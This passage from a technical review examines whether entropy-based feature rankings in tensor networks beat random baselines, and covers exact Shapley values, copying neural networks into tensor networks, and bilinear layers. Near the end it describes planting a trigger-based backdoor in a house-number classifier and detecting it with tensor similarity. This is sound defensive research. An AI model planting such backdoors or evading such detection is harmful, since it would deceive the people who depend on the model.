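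Some training methods encourage such ties between features. Liu and colleagues minimise −ln(u²/Z), where u is the score of the correct class and Z is the normalising constant. This loss is essentially the negative log-likelihood of the image and label together. Learning how pixels vary together can therefore lower the loss, even if it doesn't help the model tell the digits apart.

### Redundant features

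Redundant features cause problems for any ranking that scores features one at a time. For example, suppose a label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and there are five yes-or-no features. Features 1, 2 and 3 are copies of the reading from one sensor, which matches the label 80% of the time. Features 4 and 5 come from two separate sensors that each match it 75% of the time. The three sensors make their errors independently.

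In a Born machine with positive amplitudes, each copy of the sensor has the maximum entropy, 0.693, because the other copies determine its value. Features 4 and 5 have an entropy of only 0.246, so selecting the three features with the highest entropy selects three copies of the same sensor.

| Features kept | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| All five | 86.25% |
| The three with the highest entropy | 80% |
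| One copy and both separate sensors | 86.25% |
| Three at random, on average | 81.9% |

The separate sensors help because, when they agree, their combined evidence can outweigh that of the better one. Of the ten ways to keep three features, three reach 86.25% and seven reach 80%, so random selection does better on average than selection by entropy.

Redundancy can also make a poor ranking look good. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so removing half of them at random may barely reduce an image classifier's accuracy. A small loss after removing the lowest-ranked pixels is therefore weak evidence for a ranking unless removing as many at random causes a larger loss.

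### Handwritten digits

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) presented an early version of the same work in *Entanglement-guided architectures of machine learning by quantum tensor network*. Their main example was a classifier that tells the digit 0 from 2, and they reported that about 50 to 100 features could be enough. The 2021 version covers all ten digits, with 1,000 training images of each and a bond dimension of 32.

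The researchers train an MPS, move the features with the highest entropy to the middle of the chain, next to the label, and retrain from scratch. After a few rounds of this, most of the high-entropy features are near the middle. The researchers then cut off the ends of the chain and train a final model on the remaining features. They try this with pixels and with the output of a discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies.

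| Features | Chain reordered by entropy | Accuracy with 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Yes | 56% |
| Frequencies | No | 76% |
| Frequencies | Yes | 82% |

Using frequencies and the reordered chain, keeping a tenth of the 784 features reduced accuracy by only roughly 0.1 percentage points. With more than about 400 features, the choice of version hardly mattered.

Liu and colleagues did not include random removal or a standard feature-selection method. The version with frequencies in their original order is the closest to a baseline. In the 2018 paper, they shortened the chain by keeping the first features along a path from low to high frequencies. If they did the same in 2021, the entropy ranking was six points better than keeping the lowest frequencies, which requires no trained model. That gain is useful but much smaller than the 26 points gained by switching from pixels to frequencies.

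Ranking features by variance would be another natural baseline. In a classifier for 1 and 7, the high-entropy pixels form the shapes of the two digits overlaid, and pixels near the edge have almost no entropy. A map of each pixel's variance would probably look similar, because the edge pixels are nearly always white.

Bai, Tang and Ran (2022), in *Unsupervised Recognition of Informative Features via Tensor Network Machine Learning*, train a separate Born machine for each digit and assign an image to the digit whose model fits it best. They keep only the pixels with the highest entropy in each model. They repeated the test ten times from random starting points, with bond dimensions from 4 to 32, and the results varied little. Their accuracy was clearly higher than that of Liu and colleagues with about ten features and with roughly 100 to 300.

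Both methods rank by entropy, so the comparison can't show whether entropy is better than chance. The comparison may also be uneven, because ten models that each keep 100 pixels could together use every pixel in the image, while a single classifier would use only 100.

A feature's entropy is the same for every image, so Bai and colleagues also developed a score for individual images. They fix one pixel at its value in the image and calculate the average change in the entropy of all the others. Suppose a model has learned two equally likely records, 001 and 010. The first feature never varies and has zero entropy, while the other two have an entropy of ln 2 each. If the third feature is known to be 0, the second must be 1, so its entropy falls to zero and the average change over the first two features is −0.35. The change can also be positive if the known value rules out the most predictable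 records.

The researchers tested this score on artificial images that each contain one vertical strip. The ordinary entropy was about 0.2 everywhere a strip could appear. The change in entropy was roughly ten times as large for pixels on the strip as for others in that area. For digits and clothing, the score traced the outline of the object in each image, but the researchers judged this by eye and did not run a removal test with the score.

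For a given model, a pixel's score also depends only on that pixel's value, so a stray white dot gets the same score as a white pixel in the same place that belongs to the object. Bai and colleagues reduce this problem by fixing blocks of 3 × 3 pixels instead of single pixels.

### Particle jets and passenger records

Felser and colleagues trained a tree tensor network to classify jets, which are narrow sprays of particles produced by collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, by whether they came from a bottom quark or its antiquark. They trained it on 60% of about 700,000 simulated events. The network used 16 features. Fifteen are the charge, momentum and distance from the jet's axis for each of five particles (a muon, a kaon, a pion, an electron and a proton), and the last is the jet's total charge.

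They chose eight features using both entropy and the correlations between features. If two features are perfectly correlated, one of them is enough, so this removes some of the redundancy that entropy misses. They kept all three features each of the muon and the kaon, the charge of the pion, and the total charge. A model trained on these eight classified 62.8% of all test jets correctly, compared with 63.5% for a model trained on all 16. When the models could decline to classify uncertain jets, the figures were 69.1% and 70.3%. A model trained on the eight discarded features scored about 52%, little better than guessing.

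This is good evidence that the selection separated useful features from nearly useless ones, but it doesn't show that entropy was needed. Quarks and antiquarks have opposite charges, so a physicist would probably start with the charges. The discarded half lacked the total charge and the charges of the muon, kaon and pion. A random choice of eight of the 16 features would have a 90% chance of including at least one of the muon's charge, the kaon's charge and the total charge. Random halves would therefore probably score well above 52% on average, but Felser and colleagues did not test any. They report that their selection perfectly matched a slower, independent analysis, although that analysis compared types of particle rather than single features.

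In *Quantum-inspired event reconstruction with Tensor Networks*, Araz and Spannowsky (2021) trained an MPS to tell jets produced by top quarks from more ordinary ones, using images of 10 × 10 pixels. They used the entropy between the two sides of each link in the chain, rather than the entropy of each pixel. Where this value hardly changed along a stretch of the chain, they kept the pixel with the highest value and dropped the others.

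This left 54 of the 100 pixels. The researchers also discarded small singular values and trained the smaller network for another 50 rounds. The number of parameters fell from 390,500 to 34,160, and performance was very similar to the original's. Araz and Spannowsky compared the original MPS with a convolutional neural network, and their AUC values differed by only 0.62%. This comparison provides a baseline for accuracy but doesn't provide one for the choice of pixels.

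Constant entropy doesn't prove that features are redundant. In the earlier XOR example, if the chain is ordered x₁, x₂, y, the entropy is ln 2 at both links. The rule would therefore drop x₁ or x₂, although predicting y requires both. In the jet images, the rule mainly thins out stretches of similar pixels, so comparing it with keeping every second pixel could have been very informative.

In *Ultra-low latency quantum-inspired machine learning predictors implemented on FPGA*, Borella, Coppi and colleagues (2024) wanted classifiers small enough to run on programmable chips in less than a microsecond. As a proof of concept, they trained a tree tensor network on eight features of Titanic passengers, then another on the four features with the highest entropy. This reduced the number of parameters from 384 to 48 and lowered accuracy by a few percentage points.

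The smaller size is not evidence for the ranking, because the same design has 48 parameters with any four features. The test set contained only about 170 passengers, so the standard error of the accuracy was about 3.4 points, roughly as large as the reported drop in accuracy. There are only 70 ways to choose four features out of eight, so Borella and colleagues could have trained a model on each set as a complete baseline and reported how many did better than the model using the features chosen by entropy.

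| Study | Features kept | Random removal | Other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | As few as 20 of 784 | No | Frequencies without reordering |
| Bai and colleagues | As few as about 10 of 784 per digit | No | Another entropy ranking |
| Felser and colleagues | 8 of 16 | No | The discarded half, and an analysis by particle type |
| Araz and Spannowsky | 54 of 100 | No | Neural network, for accuracy only |
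| Borella and colleagues | 4 of 8 | No | Full model only |
| Scharf and colleagues | All | No | Planted cues |

These results also come from a small circle of researchers. Shi-Ju Ran worked on both studies of handwritten digits, and Marco Trenti of Tensor AI Solutions worked on the studies of bottom-quark jets, Titanic passengers and radar images. The results suggest that features with very low entropy are often safe to discard. Without a comparison with removing features at random, it is unclear how much of that success is due to entropy and how much to redundancy in the data.

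### Entropy and Shapley values in brain scans

*A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks* compares entropy with Shapley values but contains no removal test. The researchers used brain scans of 383 adults, of whom 128 had schizophrenia, 128 had bipolar disorder and 127 were healthy controls. Each feature is the concentration of grey matter in one brain region. For each disorder, the researchers selected 30 regions with Boruta, a standard feature-selection method, and trained an MPS classifier and an XGBoost model to tell patients from controls. They did this for 15 random splits of the data, each with 20% of the people in the test set.

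| Task | MPS, median accuracy (middle half of runs) | XGBoost, median accuracy (middle half of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder or control | 0.65 (0.64–0.69) | 0.59 (0.57–0.63) |
| Schizophrenia or control | 0.67 (0.65–0.71) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) |

The researchers report a significant difference for bipolar disorder (p ≈ 0.001) but not for schizophrenia (p ≈ 0.1). They measured the MPS's accuracy at its best point during training. If they used the test set to find that point, the reported accuracy is somewhat too high.

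They then calculated the entropy of each region from the MPS. They also built a network in which the strength of the link between two regions is the size of their correlation in the trained MPS. Five measures of centrality describe how well connected each region is in this network. For comparison, they calculated Shapley values from XGBoost. They compared only the regions that Boruta had selected in all 15 runs, which were 12 regions for schizophrenia and five of those 12 for bipolar disorder.

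The entropies and centralities varied less between runs than the Shapley values did. The researchers conclude that measures based on the tensor network are more robust and therefore valuable for identifying biological markers of the disorders. They attribute the difference to centrality depending on relatively stable correlations in the data, whereas Shapley values depend on the particular trained model. But they calculated the centralities from a trained model too, so this can't fully explain the difference.

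### Stability and correctness

A measure can be stable because it hardly responds to anything. A method that gave every region a score of 1 would be perfectly stable but uninformative. The entropies in the brain study come close to this, since they were all high and nearly uniform. The researchers interpret the uniformity as support for Boruta's selection because it suggests that all the selected regions are closely tied to the rest of the model. Even if they are right, the entropies are little help in choosing between the regions.

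High entropies also vary less for a mathematical reason. The reduced density matrix of one region has two eigenvalues, which we can write as (1 + r)/2 and (1 − r)/2. When r is small,

S ≈ ln 2 − r²/2

If r doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the entropy falls by only about 2%, from 0.688 to 0.673. Entropy near its maximum therefore changes little even when the model changes considerably.

The reliability of a ranking depends on how large the variation between runs is compared with the differences between features. Suppose one method gives two features average scores of 0.685 and 0.690, with a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the variation is normal and independent, the first method puts the features in the wrong order in 36% of runs and the second in only 0.2%, even though the first method's scores vary far less relative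 to their averages (about 1.5%).

Some of the centrality measures have stability built in. PageRank, for example, combines a region's connections with an equal share for everyone:

score = 0.85 × (score received from connected regions) + 0.15/N

where N is the number of regions. If the researchers replaced 0.85 with 0 and 0.15 with 1, every region would score 1/N in every run. PageRank can still be informative at the usual setting, but some of its stability comes from the formula.

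The random starting point may also contribute to the stability. An MPS filled with random numbers typically has near-maximal entropy for every feature if its bond dimension is large. The MPS in the brain study had a bond dimension of 400, which allows more than four million parameters, but each training set included only about 204 people. With so little data, some of the initial entanglement may survive training. The abrupt reorganisation during training lowered the entropy at the links of the chain, but single-feature entropies can stay high even when link entropies fall. Calculating the single-feature entropies before training would show how much they changed.

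The choice of regions and the data splits also make stable results more likely. Boruta had already selected the 12 and five regions consistently, and any two random training sets share about 80% of their members. A measure that is stable under these conditions could still change with patients from another hospital.

The most central regions included Heschl's gyrus, which processes sound, and the insula. Earlier research links both to schizophrenia, which makes the result more plausible. However, Boruta had already selected the 12 regions for helping to distinguish patients from controls, so even a random ranking would have put a plausible region at the top.

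The variation in the Shapley values may have been correct. If two regions carry similar information, XGBoost may rely on one of them when trained on one data split and on the other when trained on the next, and accurate Shapley values would reflect that change.

Models that make almost the same predictions can use different features. In the study of bottom-quark jets, the outputs of the tree tensor network and a neural network had a correlation of 0.97, and their accuracy was almost identical. Yet Felser and colleagues found that the tensor network relied more on the muon. Shapley values computed for XGBoost therefore can't show whether the entropies of an MPS correctly reflect which features the MPS uses.

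### Separating the method from the model

The brain study compared entropy in an MPS with Shapley values in XGBoost, so both the model and the explanation method differed. Entropy requires a tensor network, but Shapley values work with any model, so the researchers could also calculate them for the MPS. They would need to define an absent feature the same way for both models.

| Comparison | What differs |
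|---|---|
| Shapley values in the MPS and in XGBoost | The model |
| Entropy and Shapley values in the same MPS | The method |

If the Shapley values in the MPS were as stable as the entropies, the extra variation would come from XGBoost. If they varied as much as those in XGBoost, it would come from the Shapley method. If they fell in between, both would contribute. The researchers should compare how similar the rankings are from run to run, since the raw scores have different scales. They should also include the entropies of untrained networks, to see how much stability is possible without training.

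The next step would be to test which ranking is more useful for prediction. For each split, the researchers would choose regions using only the training set, keep the top five or ten from each method, and retrain both models on them. They would also train a simpler model, such as logistic regression, in case a ranking suits only the model that produced it. Each result would need to beat the accuracy obtained with many random sets of the same number of regions.

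The researchers could also test the rankings with planted features whose usefulness is known in advance. They could shuffle one region's values among the participants and add the result as a new column, which would have no real connection with the diagnosis. A good ranking for accuracy should place this column near the bottom. They could then add an exact copy of a useful region. Retraining without the copy should make little difference, so a method that ranks both the copy and the original near the top is a poor way to choose a small set of features, even if it describes the model correctly.

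The main obstacle to comparing the rankings is the small amount of data. Each test set contained about 51 people, so the standard error of a single accuracy figure is nearly seven percentage points. Averaging over 15 splits reduces this error less than it would with independent test sets, because the same people appear in many of them. A reliable comparison would probably need many more participants, ideally from hospitals that did not contribute to the original data.

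## Exact Shapley values and the conversion of neural networks into tensor networks

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for most models. With the 30 regions in the brain study, the calculation would cover about a billion subsets. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, prove that exact values can be computed efficiently for an MPS, but not for tensor networks in general.

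### The complexity result

The result uses three terms from the theory of computation:

- An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its cost grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
- #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting the settings of many switches that make a logical formula true. A fast algorithm for any #P-hard problem would solve all of them quickly, and few researchers expect one to exist.
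- NC is the class of problems that many processors can solve together in polylogarithmic time, which grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. The number of processors can grow polynomially.

Computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard for tensor networks of arbitrary shape. Marzouk and colleagues prove this by converting a logical formula into a tensor network in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for computing Shapley values on that network could then be used to quickly count the variable assignments that make the formula true.

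For an MPS, which the paper calls a tensor train, the same problem takes polynomial time on one processor and polylogarithmic time on many. The theorem requires two chains, one for the model and one for the distribution that supplies the absent features. The second chain can represent independent features, the records of a dataset, a hidden Markov model or a Born machine. The proof has four steps:

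1. Give each feature a small tensor that works as a switch. In one position, it passes the record's own value to the model, and in the other, it passes a value from the distribution.
2. Connect the model and the distribution through these switches. The result contains v(S) for every subset S, and it is still a chain.
3. Write the Shapley weights as another chain. This is possible because a weight depends only on the number of features in S, which a chain can count as it goes along.
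4. Join the chains, insert the record and contract. Processors can multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, so 1,000 features need only ten rounds.

A polynomial-time computation can still be impractical, because the bond dimensions of the three chains multiply. The chain of weights alone can need a bond dimension of n² for n features. A Born machine's probabilities are squared amplitudes, so their chain has a bond dimension of up to χ². If an analyst used the cybersecurity model, with 23 features and χ of about 120, as both the model and the distribution, the direct construction would have a bond dimension of 120² × 120² × 23², or about 10¹¹, and sampling would probably be faster.

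The theorem also leaves out two of the most natural uses of a Born machine. It applies to a record's probability but not directly to its NLL, because the logarithm of an MPS is not generally a small MPS. It covers only independent averaging. The same construction doesn't work for conditional averaging, which divides by the probability of the present features, because that probability is different for every subset.

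Explaining an MPS with Shapley values is therefore still post hoc. The analyst has to choose an output, a record and a definition of "absent", then run a separate procedure. The advantage is that the result has no sampling error. In the earlier example of two sensors, an exact algorithm with independent averaging would still give −2 to the sensor that picks up only the disturbance.

### Decision trees and binarised networks

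Marzouk and colleagues extend the result to other models by rewriting them as chains. A decision tree sends each record through a series of tests to a leaf. Each path is a product of conditions on individual features, so the tree is a sum of these products, and the number of paths sets the bond dimension. Linear models, ensembles of trees and linear recurrent networks can also be rewritten as chains.

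Fast exact algorithms for trees, such as TreeSHAP, already existed. The new result adds parallel computation and a wider choice of distributions. In the brain study, for example, the same distribution could supply values for the absent regions for both XGBoost and the MPS.

Exact Shapley values are much harder to compute for neural networks. The problem is intractable even for a single neuron with yes-or-no inputs and a sigmoid activation, a smooth S-shaped function. Marzouk and colleagues therefore study binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. Each neuron in such a network switches on when at least R of its inputs match the signs of their weights.

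| Restriction on the binarised network | Cost of exact Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Fixed depth, even one hidden layer | NP-hard |
| Fixed width | Polynomial, but the power can grow with the width |
| Fixed width and fixed R | Polynomial, with a power that doesn't depend on either |

The conversion to an MPS takes time proportional to R^W, where W is the width, multiplied by a polynomial in the other sizes. For R = 5, this factor is about 10 million at a width of 10 and about 8 × 10⁶⁹ at a width of 100. A deep network can be practical to convert if it is very narrow, but useful networks are rarely that narrow.

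### Shapley values from a fitted tensor network

An analyst can also fit a tensor network to a model's outputs and compute Shapley values for the fitted version. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, call their version of this approach TN-SHAP. It needs a multilinear function, in which no term contains the same encoded feature twice. For example, let

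f = 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ + 6x₁x₂x₃

where every feature is 1 in the record and 0 when absent. Feature 1 adds 2 on its own, 6 if feature 2 is already present, 2 if feature 3 is, and 12 if both are. The Shapley value needs only the totals for each subset size, which are 2, 8 and 12, and it equals 2/3 + 8/6 + 12/3 = 6.

TN-SHAP finds the totals without going through the subsets. For each of the other features, it feeds the network t times the vector for "present" plus the vector for "absent". When the product is multiplied out, each present feature contributes one factor of t:

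G(t) = 2 + 8t + 12t²

G is 2, 9 and 22 at t = 0, 0.5 and 1, and these three values determine the three coefficients. With n features, the method evaluates the tensor network 2n times for each Shapley value.

The computed values are exact for the fitted tensor network. If its output is within ε of the original neural network's for every subset of present features, each Shapley value is within 2ε of the neural network's. The bound is 4ε for an interaction between two features and doubles with each additional feature in the interaction.

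Heidari and colleagues tested the method on small neural networks with 8 to 10 inputs, for which they could calculate the true values from all subsets. They fitted one tensor network to a neighbourhood of 100 similar records, using about 250 queries to the original neural network. The table gives their results for diabetes data. Accuracy is the cosine similarity with the true values, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. KernelSHAP-IQ is a sampling method, shown here with 100 and 1,000 queries.

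| | TN-SHAP accuracy | TN-SHAP time, without and with fitting | KernelSHAP-IQ, 100 queries | KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.994 | 2.8 ms, 68.2 ms | 0.990 in 87.5 ms | 0.980 in 635 ms |
| Pairs | 0.637 | 3.9 ms, 69.3 ms | 0.498 in 87.5 ms | 0.633 in 633 ms |
| Groups of three | 0.143 | 5.1 ms, 70.5 ms | 0.085 in 178 ms | 0.175 in 738 ms |

The paper reports speedups of 25 to 1,000 times, excluding fitting time. For single features in this table, the speedup over the faster version of KernelSHAP-IQ is 31 times without fitting and 1.3 times with it. For pairs, TN-SHAP is about nine times as fast as the sampling method at similar accuracy, with fitting included. Neither method gives useful values for groups of three.

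With ten features there are only 1,024 subsets, so an analyst could evaluate all of them. A fast method matters more with 50 or 100 features, but the researchers tested those sizes on artificial functions that depended on only a tenth of their inputs. TN-SHAP identified between 64% and 98% of the relevant features on average, compared with the 10% expected from random selection. Heidari and colleagues say the method can perform poorly when a network's output changes abruptly or its activations saturate. They suggest a smaller neighbourhood, a richer encoding or a larger bond dimension in those cases.

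### Rank and interactions between groups of features

A small chain-shaped tensor network can represent the values of all feature subsets only if the table of those values has low rank at every cut of the chain. *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (Katar, 2026) relates this rank to interactions between features.

A Harsanyi dividend is the part of the output that appears only when a whole group of features is present. In the example above, the dividends are 2 for feature 1, 4 for features 1 and 2, and 6 for all three. Now divide the features into a left and a right part. Let C be the matrix of dividends for groups with members on both sides, and let χ be the smallest bond dimension that represents the table exactly at this cut. Katar proves that

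rank C ≤ χ ≤ rank C + 2

Converting subset values into dividends applies an invertible 2 × 2 matrix to each feature separately, which doesn't change the rank. Only the first row and first column of the full dividend matrix lie outside C, and they can add at most 2 to the rank.

The rank counts independent patterns of interaction, which is different from how many interactions there are or how strong they are:

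| Function of the features present | Interactions across the cut | χ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if all features are present, otherwise 0 | One | 1 |
| Weighted sum with nonzero weights | None | 2 |
| Product of factors (none equal to 1) minus 1 | Every possible group | 2 |
| Only pairwise interactions, six features on each side | Up to 36 pairs | At most 8 |

A function with no interactions can need a larger bond dimension than one whose output stays constant until every feature is present. Like entanglement entropy, bond dimension gives a single number for each cut, which is a poor summary of how the features on either side are related. Katar's rank, however, describes how a model's output for one record changes as features are added or removed, rather than a learned distribution.

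Katar also measured these tables in six language models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Mistral families. Each of the 24 sentences had twelve words, so every table had 4,096 entries. The approximate ranks were moderate, and lower when the chain followed the word order than when it followed a random order. Groups of three or more words accounted for 14% to 27% of the variance. These results are encouraging for methods like TN-SHAP, but twelve words is a very short prompt. Sentences with negation tended to have more interaction across the middle, though the difference was significant in only two of the six models, even before correction for multiple comparisons.

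### Copying a neural network from its outputs

TN-SHAP fits a small region around a record. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues try to turn a whole neural network into a single MPS, and their algorithm needs only the network's outputs:

1. Choose N records, called pivots, from the training data or a similar source.
2. For each feature, join the beginning of every pivot to the end of every other pivot, and vary the feature in between. Query the network at each of these combinations.
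3. Mix the answers at random and apply singular value decomposition to keep the most important directions. Their number becomes the bond dimension.
4. Solve for each small tensor by least squares.

The algorithm goes through the chain only once, but it makes roughly N²dn queries, where N is the number of pivots, d the number of values or encoding functions per feature, and n the number of features. For N = 100, d = 2 and n = 500, that is on the order of 10 million queries.

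The researchers copied a network that recognises handwritten digits and several that classify voices as male or female. To copy the voice classifiers, they used only the predicted class, which may be all an outsider can see.

| Original network | Original accuracy | MPS copy | Copy after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98% | 75–80% in many cases | Not reported |
| Voices | About 85% | 70–75% | 78–80% |

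These losses are large, and the numerical outputs differed even more than the predicted classes. For test digits, the researchers plotted the relative errors on a scale from 10 to 100,000, where 1 means an error as large as the output. More pivots made the voice copies more accurate and consistent, but a larger bond dimension could make them worse because errors accumulated along the chain.

The researchers demonstrated interpretability with an example from physics, the AKLT state. It describes a chain of magnetic particles, each with three possible settings, and has a kind of order that no local measurement can detect. The researchers queried the amplitudes of selected configurations and built an MPS from them. They used its tensors to calculate a number that is −1 for this kind of order and +1 for an ordinary phase. With 12 pivots, the MPS matched the state exactly for chains of 100, 200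 and 500 particles. With 6 pivots, the MPS still contained errors, but the number was already −1.

A copy can therefore get an important property right before it gets every output right. But the researchers describe this example as a proof of principle, and it was an unusually easy case. The AKLT state has an exact MPS with a bond dimension of 2, which they set in advance, and they drew the pivots from the state itself. They also queried the state directly instead of a trained neural network.

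### When an explanation of the copy applies to the original

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues aim to use the neural network as a guide to a new approximation of the distribution behind the data, rather than to copy the network faithfully. A tensor network that disagrees with the neural network could therefore be closer to the true distribution. But its probabilities and entropies then explain the tensor network rather than the neural network, so Rudin's objection to explanations that come from a second model applies in full.

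High agreement on test data would not guarantee matching Shapley values either. Suppose two columns, x₁ and x₂, always hold the same value, with an average of 0. The original network outputs x₁ and the copy outputs x₂, so they agree on every real record. For a record with x₁ = x₂ = 1, independent averaging gives the two features Shapley values of 1 and 0 in the original but 0 and 1 in the copy, because it uses records where x₁ and x₂ differ, and the models disagree on those. Conditional averaging avoids such records and gives each feature 0.5 in both models.

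The agreement needed therefore depends on the explanation:

| Explanation taken from the copy | What must match the original |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, independent averaging | Outputs for records mixed with values from other records |
| Shapley values, conditional averaging | Outputs for records that can occur |
| Marginal probabilities | Sums of outputs over all possible inputs |
| Entanglement entropies | Amplitudes, including their signs |
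| Preferred pattern of a hidden unit | The unit itself, which the copy doesn't contain |

For Shapley values, an analyst can test the first condition by choosing subsets at random, feeding the same mixed records to both models and comparing the averages. The largest difference found is a lower estimate of ε in the bound of Heidari and colleagues. The bound requires the largest difference over all subsets, so this estimate isn't a guarantee, but it is much more relevant than test-set accuracy.

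### Networks made of bilinear layers

Researchers can avoid copying by training a network that is already made of tensors. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, replace the usual nonlinear layer with a bilinear one:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here W and V are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Any weighted sum of the layer's outputs can be written as xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix that anyone can calculate from the weights. Its eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ give

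xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ (vᵢ·x)²

For example, x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The output is high when the two inputs have the same sign and low when they have opposite signs.

This form answers some post-hoc questions exactly. Among inputs of a fixed length, the one with the highest output points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so activation maximisation needs no search. The other eigenvectors describe everything else that affects the output, and together with the eigenvalues they determine the whole function, unlike the pair of extreme inputs that Geirhos and colleagues considered. If absent features are set to zero, the Shapley value of feature i is also simple:

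φᵢ = xᵢ (Qx)ᵢ

The formula gives each feature its own squared term and half of every term it shares with another feature. But a bilinear network has no distribution over its inputs, so it can't provide the marginal probabilities or entropies that a Born machine can.

In a classifier of handwritten digits, the two most important eigenvectors for the digit 5 respond to its top stroke in different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The most important eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. In models trained without added noise, some eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to design patterns that made the classifier fail, without running it on any images. *Weight-based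 Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the same idea, found that noise during training and a penalty on large weights made the eigenvectors easier to interpret.

A stronger test used a task with a known answer. A network had to label an image "true" if it resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Earlier researchers had worked out this rule from an ordinary network, using several methods, the original dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the task and found the rule in its leading eigenvector. They could not apply the method to the original network.

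In language models, the inputs and outputs of a layer have no obvious meaning, so Pearce and colleagues labelled them with latents from sparse autoencoders. Their explanation therefore starts from the weights but relies on a post-hoc, data-dependent method for its labels. In one example, which they say they cherry-picked, the layer combines "not" with a word of negative sentiment to make positive words more likely. In models with 6, 12 and 16 layers, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most output latents with a correlation above 0.75, measured only on inputs that activated the latent.

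### Comparing networks through their tensors

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use the same kind of network to measure how far two models compute the same function. Their tensor similarity is

sim(A, B) = E[A(x)·B(x)] / √( E‖A(x)‖² × E‖B(x)‖² )

where E is the average over random inputs from a standard normal distribution. Nobody has to sample these inputs, because the average follows from the weights. For a single layer, the similarity is 1 if and only if one function is a positive multiple of the other.

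The guarantee is weaker for deeper networks. Handling the full tensor exactly would take too much computation, so the researchers remove redundant differences one layer at a time. For example, a network that squares x₁ and x₂ and then multiplies the results computes the same function, x₁²x₂², as one that multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then squares the result, yet the paper's layer-by-layer formula gives them a similarity of 0. Two deep networks with a similarity of 1 still compute the same function up to scale, but networks with a low similarity may do so too.

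In the main experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor in a one-layer classifier of house numbers by continuing its training with a small black diamond added to 10% of the images and those images labelled 9. The trigger then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was 81%. The researchers compared versions of the network saved before and after this change. The table shows the average similarity within each group of versions minus the average similarity between the groups, so a higher number means a clearer difference.

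| Basis of comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected a change that was almost invisible on clean images, without knowledge of the trigger. But it requires a trusted earlier version for comparison. It also responds to harmless changes, and in another experiment it changed sharply when the researchers added the digit 9 to the training data in the normal way. The score can point to the affected output, but someone still has to find out what changed. Random inputs also don't resemble house numbers, so two networks could get a low score because of differences that never matter in use.

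### Distance from frontier language models

| Work | Largest network studied | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heidari and colleagues | 8–10 inputs, for real data | Depends on the local fit |
| Pareja Monturiol and colleagues | 400 inputs and about 300,000 weights | From 98% to 75–80% for digits |
| Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues | Two-layer language model with 2,885,632 parameters | No comparison with a standard model |
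| Pearce and colleagues | 16-layer language model | Equal loss for equal training time, marginally higher for equal data |

Developers of the most capable models rarely publish their sizes, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 350,000 times as many as the language model in the tensor similarity experiments has, and almost three quarters of that smaller model's parameters are word embeddings and output weights. Even the 500-million-parameter tensor models mentioned earlier, which provide evidence only about accuracy, are one two-thousandth the size of Kimi K2.

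Accuracy may be a smaller obstacle than these gaps in size suggest. Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers perform better than an older standard type of layer and only slightly worse than SwiGLU, the type common in current language models. Computing tensor similarity also takes a moderate amount of computation, with only a few matrix products for each bilinear layer.

Today's leading models use nonlinear functions that these methods can't handle exactly, so developers would have to train new models with a different design. Even then, a deep model would be hard to interpret. Each bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial, so 16 layers can reach a degree of 65,536. The eigenvectors of one layer explain how it combines its own inputs, but those inputs depend on all the earlier layers.
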